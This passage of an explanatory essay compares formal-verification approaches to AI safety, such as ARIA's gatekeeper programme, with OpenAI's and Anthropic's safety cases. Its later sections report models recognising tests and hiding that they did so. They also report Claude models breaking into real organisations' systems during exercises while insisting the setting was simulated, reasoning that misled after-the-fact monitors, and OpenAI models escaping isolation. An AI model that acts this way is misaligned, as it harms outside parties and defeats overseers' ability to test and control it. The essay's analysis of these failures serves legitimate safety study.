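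Another commenter called the prospect of verifying any non-trivial safety property "risible". The commenter also claimed, mistakenly, that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. The guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and a monitor can detect when it no longer is. In the 2024 paper's example of a driverless car, monitors check the model's assumptions during the journey and hand over to a backup system if those assumptions fail.

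### From a gatekeeper to a firewall

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, put £59 million into this approach through a programme directed by Dalrymple. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that the agency compared the guarantees it wanted with safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA planned to demonstrate the idea in one domain by the end of the programme.

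The original plan had three parts: mathematical languages and tools, machine learning to build the gatekeeper, and applications. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams across the UK would work on applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

ARIA had been about to award £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning part, but dropped that part in November 2025 and put the money into the tools instead. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would have been selected.

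ARIA later cancelled the next round of physical applications, though the nine existing projects could finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to release powerful AI than a general chatbot, but cancelled the round because this plan assumed that dangerous models might not become openly available, which had proved false. By May 2026, Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director and also considered a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, as she wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis.

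These reasons are political rather than mathematical. A gatekeeper doesn't protect against someone who uses an equally powerful model without one. Matthias had made a similar objection to Arkin's governor, that an army could switch it off if it wanted badly enough to win.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Dalrymple's favourite example in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections to power grids and water systems. Some of the projects aim to contain AI agents. It is much easier to specify that an agent cannot leave a computer than that it does no harm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends verification partly because agents may attack weaknesses in the systems around them.

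A computer is also easier to model than a hospital. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), points out that an attack made purely by sending data has to exploit something the code does, and engineers can in principle describe everything the code does. The call excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit wrong settings or tamper with a supplier's products, and it estimates that purely technical attacks account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

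The call states that a specification may be incomplete and that a proof's assumptions may fail in use. Teams therefore spend six weeks of each eight-week cycle building and verifying something, and an independent team then spends a week trying to break it. Most of machine ethics lacked this combination of proof and hostile testing.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its results so far are mostly foundational. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects on subjects such as probability and specification languages, some finished and others still active. One applications team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA's accounts do not describe a gatekeeper controlling a real grid or clinical trial. The cybersecurity projects were due to begin in September 2026, so it is too early to judge them.

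ARIA has ended up close to the use of formal methods that Hatfield-Dodds favoured, which is to have AI write verified software. It gave other reasons for the change, including the pace of AI, which is plausible. Still, the programme has moved from physical systems, where world models are hardest to build, to computers, where they are easiest.

### Proofs by the million lines

The traditional objection to formal verification was its cost. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly one and a half lines per person per working day. Few companies would pay for that, and laboratories that built a robot in a few months could not have considered it.

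AI has changed this quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs, an average of almost 1.5 million lines per library. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how its author, a specialist in formal methods, worked alone for five weeks with ordinary AI subscriptions to build and verify a whole system, from the application down to the chip design. The author does not claim that others could do the same.

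In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A small program checks every step, so nobody needs to read such a proof line by line to trust it. Long or expensive proofs are therefore no longer sufficient reason to reject a proof-based safety method.

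Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis states, and its truth does not depend on a sensor. Claims that a robot will behave ethically lack both advantages. When Furbach and colleagues rebuilt the 2006 hospital example, their prover needed only seconds to show that code O* leads to the best outcome if the robots obey. The weak points were the ranking of outcomes and whether the robots would obey, and making proofs easier to produce would not have helped with either.

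Measures of AI's progress in verification often leave out the specification too. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark in which existing models were given formal specifications and produced programs verified to meet them for 82% of tasks in one language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. She also says that AI helped produce a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This property is valuable, but on its own it would also hold for a program that returned every file unchanged and compressed nothing.

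Ammann acknowledges the problem, writing that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to examine carefully. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise asks anyone relying on a proof to check that the verified model matches the system actually built. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits. Part of the argument is that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Engineers solve many problems of this type every day, so that alone need not stop them, but the difficulty of saying what people mean is more serious.

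Fast proof can help people find mistakes in a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticise them and look for cases where two of them give different results. For the medicine robot, it could compare the two versions of the dose limit and show the doctor the case of a patient who takes eight tablets around midnight. The doctor would see at once which rule was wrong. Exploring alternatives like this was impractical when each proof took years, but engineers could now try hundreds of versions in a day. The same kind of comparison might have helped with the smart home that left its residents in a fire, as long as somebody recognised the result as wrong.

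This works best when people know the right answer once they see the case. It will not settle whether the robot should bring a fourth glass of wine, because people who fully understand the case still disagree. ARIA is funding research on how groups with different views could agree on acceptable risks. The research is worth funding, but reaching such agreement is a task for politics and ethics more than for theorem proving.

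World models benefit less from AI. AI can write them faster, and easier proofs make it practical to reason about larger ones. Proofs can also show which assumptions a guarantee depends on most, so engineers know what to measure first. But a model can be consistent and detailed and still be wrong, and reasoning within it cannot reveal the error. For example, engineers can only learn how often two tablets stick together in the dispenser by running it and counting.

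## How do AI companies' current safety assurances compare?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, cannot yet offer the kind of proof that Guaranteed Safe AI calls for, and neither claims a guarantee. They still have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to train further, use in-house or release, and they now publish much of their reasoning. Each company describes how its models should behave, tests how they actually behave, sets up safeguards in case they misbehave, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

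### What OpenAI and Anthropic assert

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Ideally these documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI called such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

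In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described four layers of protection: alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend; sandboxing, which limits what the model can reach; safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions; and monitoring. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training because it does not think alignment alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move to wider use, but it depends most on alignment after release, when failures could affect the most people.

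Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has barred the company from deploying a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group advises on what is sufficient, but OpenAI's leaders, who are overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity for the first time. That level also requires safeguards during development.

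Anthropic rates the risk that misalignment, or model behaviour at odds with the company's intentions, will lead to a catastrophe. It judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June 2026, it also rated the risk from Claude Mythos 5 "very low". The summary of the system card, the report that accompanies a new model, gave the rating as "low" by mistake, and Anthropic corrected this on 25 June. By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment to "low rather than very low" with the release of Mythos 5.1, citing "increased uncertainty" after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the risk at "low".

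Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the risk rating was again "low". Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls this part of the system card a "delta", or update, so the fuller argument is presumably in the risk report Anthropic published in August.

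A "low" rating means that some risk remains. It is also a judgement, because no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind and so nobody can measure the risk directly.

### Codes for a model to learn

Both companies also publish something like an ethical code. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement for cases their instructions don't cover.

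Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic too prefers judgement to detailed rules, apart from a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping someone build a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. It concedes in the constitution that its training is imperfect and that a model could have bad values, which is one reason it asks Claude not to undermine human oversight.

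Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the companies intend their models to behave. Bringsjord and colleagues could assume that their hospital robots would obey the ethical code they were given. OpenAI and Anthropic use their documents to guide training, and then mainly have to test whether the model learned to follow them.

### Inside a safety case

Test results alone do not show that a model is safe to use. A safety case sets out the argument for why those results are enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that the argument must be structured and defensible, and that it applies to a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so people have to decide how much risk they will accept before anyone can judge the argument.

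Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to draft medicine orders, which a pharmacist then approves or rejects. The table sketches a safety case for this agent, using invented figures, and compares it with the verified aircraft agent that Dennis and colleagues described in 2016.

| Part | AI agent that drafts medicine orders | Uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most one dangerous order in 50,000 reaches a patient | The agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one |
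| Argument | The agent seldom drafts a dangerous order, and the pharmacist catches nearly all of those | The agent chooses correctly for every combination of violated principles |
| Evidence | 30 dangerous drafts in 30,000 test orders; pharmacists caught 99% of errors planted in a trial | The model checker's results |
| Assumptions | Real orders resemble the test orders; the agent's errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones | The ranking of principles is right; another system correctly reports which principles each plan violates |

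The agent drafts a dangerous order once in 1,000 times and the pharmacist misses one in 100 of those, so about one order in 100,000 should harm somebody. That is half the rate the hospital agreed to accept. But a language model's mistakes often look plausible. If the pharmacist catches only 80% of them, a dangerous order gets through once in every 5,000 orders, which is ten times the accepted rate. A good safety case would state the assumption that the pharmacist catches the agent's mistakes as reliably as planted ones, and would include a trial using the agent's own mistakes.

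The hospital's claim covers what reaches patients, which is what they care about, but it allows some failures. The aircraft theorem allows none, but it covers only the agent's choices. An advantage of a safety case is that it could include such a theorem as one piece of evidence and tests of the cameras as another. Its weakness is that a long, well-organised argument can look stronger than its weakest assumption.

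*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) groups the possible arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several of these in eight numbered claims. It argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that harm from their known misalignment should be low, and that safeguards would probably prevent that misalignment from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the assessment, a small step towards relying on AI advisers.

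The stated confidence varies considerably between claims. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour in general. If a model did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The overall rating therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is absent.

Four arguments support that claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how the current models were trained, and an alignment assessment. None alone supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they are fairly independent.

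Suppose a model has a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and two findings are each four times as likely if the model is aligned. The first finding lowers the chance to about 6%, and the second lowers it to about 1.5%. But if both findings come from the same kind of test, and a misaligned model that passed the first test would also pass the second, the second finding adds nothing and the chance stays at about 6%.

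Another of the eight claims is that Anthropic's "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning the company has adequately considered how a catastrophe might happen. The smart home that left its residents in a fire shows how serious the consequences of overlooking a danger can be.

### When a model suspects a test

In the limitations of its August report, Anthropic says that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines this as the ability to tell a test from real use and change behaviour accordingly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

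Engineers can learn something about how the medicine robot's dispenser will work on the ward from a trial, because it works the same way whether or not anyone is watching. But a language model that behaves well in a test it recognises may behave well in general, or only when it suspects that somebody is checking.

Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no bad behaviour. If the scenarios are typical of real use, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model identified 960 of the scenarios as likely tests, and might have acted differently otherwise, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it does not identify a test. From those 40, the testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%.

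This is the pessimistic case, since a model's output can mention that it may be in a test without this changing its behaviour. If the same suspicion appears just as often in real use, the tests may be quite representative. The 96% figure therefore shows only that Mythos 5.2's good results are weaker evidence than they look, not that it behaves worse outside tests.

Testers can't rely on excluding the cases in which a model says it suspects a test, because models do not always say so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports the UK institute's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. The rise in recognition and the fall in disclosure both make testing harder. Apollo Research wants testers to have deeper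 access to models so that they can examine more than outward behaviour.

Some of the evidence for Mythos 5.2 comes from tests that the model may have recognised as tests. Help Net Security reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This large improvement probably reflects a real change. However, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

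Tests can also miss a fault because nobody looked for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on tasks for long periods. The limited number of staff who used it saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access.

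### Simulations connected to real systems

The incidents that led Anthropic to change its risk rating happened during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner, in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In seven runs involving four models, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic described three incidents in July 2026 and added a fourth, from January, in a longer assessment in September.

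The exercise was harmless only if the environment was isolated, which is the same kind of assumption as the medicine robot's that its dispenser releases one tablet at a time. Checking the connection could have shown whether the environment was isolated. It was not, and the remaining protection was that the models would notice and stop.

Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model eventually identified its surroundings as real and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on. Claude Mythos 5, whose conduct worried Anthropic most, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not.

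In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers edited the record to make the real setting clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier steps, were much more likely to think the setting was real. Anthropic called this biased reasoning, and also found the models reckless in pursuing their tasks.

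Mythos 5 harmed real organisations, but if the sentences it wrote counted as its beliefs, it would still have met the standard of never choosing what it believes to be unsafe. Unlike the aircraft that lands on a sleeping person it hasn't detected, the model mostly had the information it needed, but interpreted it in a way that let the task continue.

Anthropic later tested its monitors on the incidents. Those designed to review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that the environment was simulated misled them too. One mistake could therefore defeat both the model's own judgment and a monitor meant to check it. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

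In its audits before release, Anthropic had found no sign of misalignment this serious. The Mythos 5 incident happened during a type of test that Anthropic regularly runs before release, so it had probably already occurred when the company rated that model's risk "very low" in June. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the lower rate means for their behaviour on real systems.

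OpenAI had a different failure in July, when models in an internal cybersecurity test got round the controls meant to isolate them, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models' own actions broke the assumption that they were isolated, whereas an engineer proving something about the e-puck can safely assume that the robot will stay in its arena.

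### Disclosure, government testers and outside auditors

Companies now disclose far more about such failures than the surveys of machine ethics found for most prototypes. After the July report, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for similar cases and found none as serious. It published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident and corrected its earlier account. OpenAI lets any employee propose disclosing an incident, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and investigates safeguard failures even when nobody is harmed. Both companies still largely decide for themselves what to publish.

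Outsiders can check some of the companies' assurances, whereas they seldom checked the prototypes. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for at least eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published their own reports on the OpenAI incident.

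Governments now test AI models too. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three tasks for those who oversee AI: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. The institute's own tests carry risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in one test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on live systems after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

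Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have those standards to audit against. OpenAI has supported two Californian bills, one on independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

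An auditor checking only internal controls could confirm that a company ran its tests and followed its procedures. This would be like verifying that the medicine robot keeps *n* at 4 or below. To find out whether the tests predict real behaviour, auditors would need to run some tests of their own and compare the results with records of how the system behaved in use.

There is some evidence that companies act on their assessments. OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model in September, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access. Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since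 built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is a modest promise about one mechanism, and outsiders with access could test it by timing how long the system takes.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The companies' claims differ from those made in machine ethics in subject as well as strength. Bringsjord and Arkin wanted robots to obey an ethical code in every decision, whereas Anthropic's rating concerns the risk of catastrophe. A model with a low rating could still lie to a lonely patient or give cruel advice without making the rating less accurate. The Model Spec and the constitution cover such conduct, but they are statements of intent and include no estimate of how often a model departs from them.

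The systems also fail in different ways. Unlike most of the prototypes, a language model can read an ordinary request, and it will usually understand that the daisies on the table are not for eating, which Jean Kerr's children did not. This is a great advantage over a list of formulas. But a language model may also suspect that it is being tested, or talk its monitor into accepting a false account of its surroundings. A robot on a five-by-five grid could do neither, so its builders could trust its test results, at least for the situations they had tested.

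The prototypes stayed in laboratories and simulations, so nobody had to decide whether they were safe enough for the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have to make that decision every few months about products they want to sell, and much of the risk falls on people who had no say in how much risk was acceptable.
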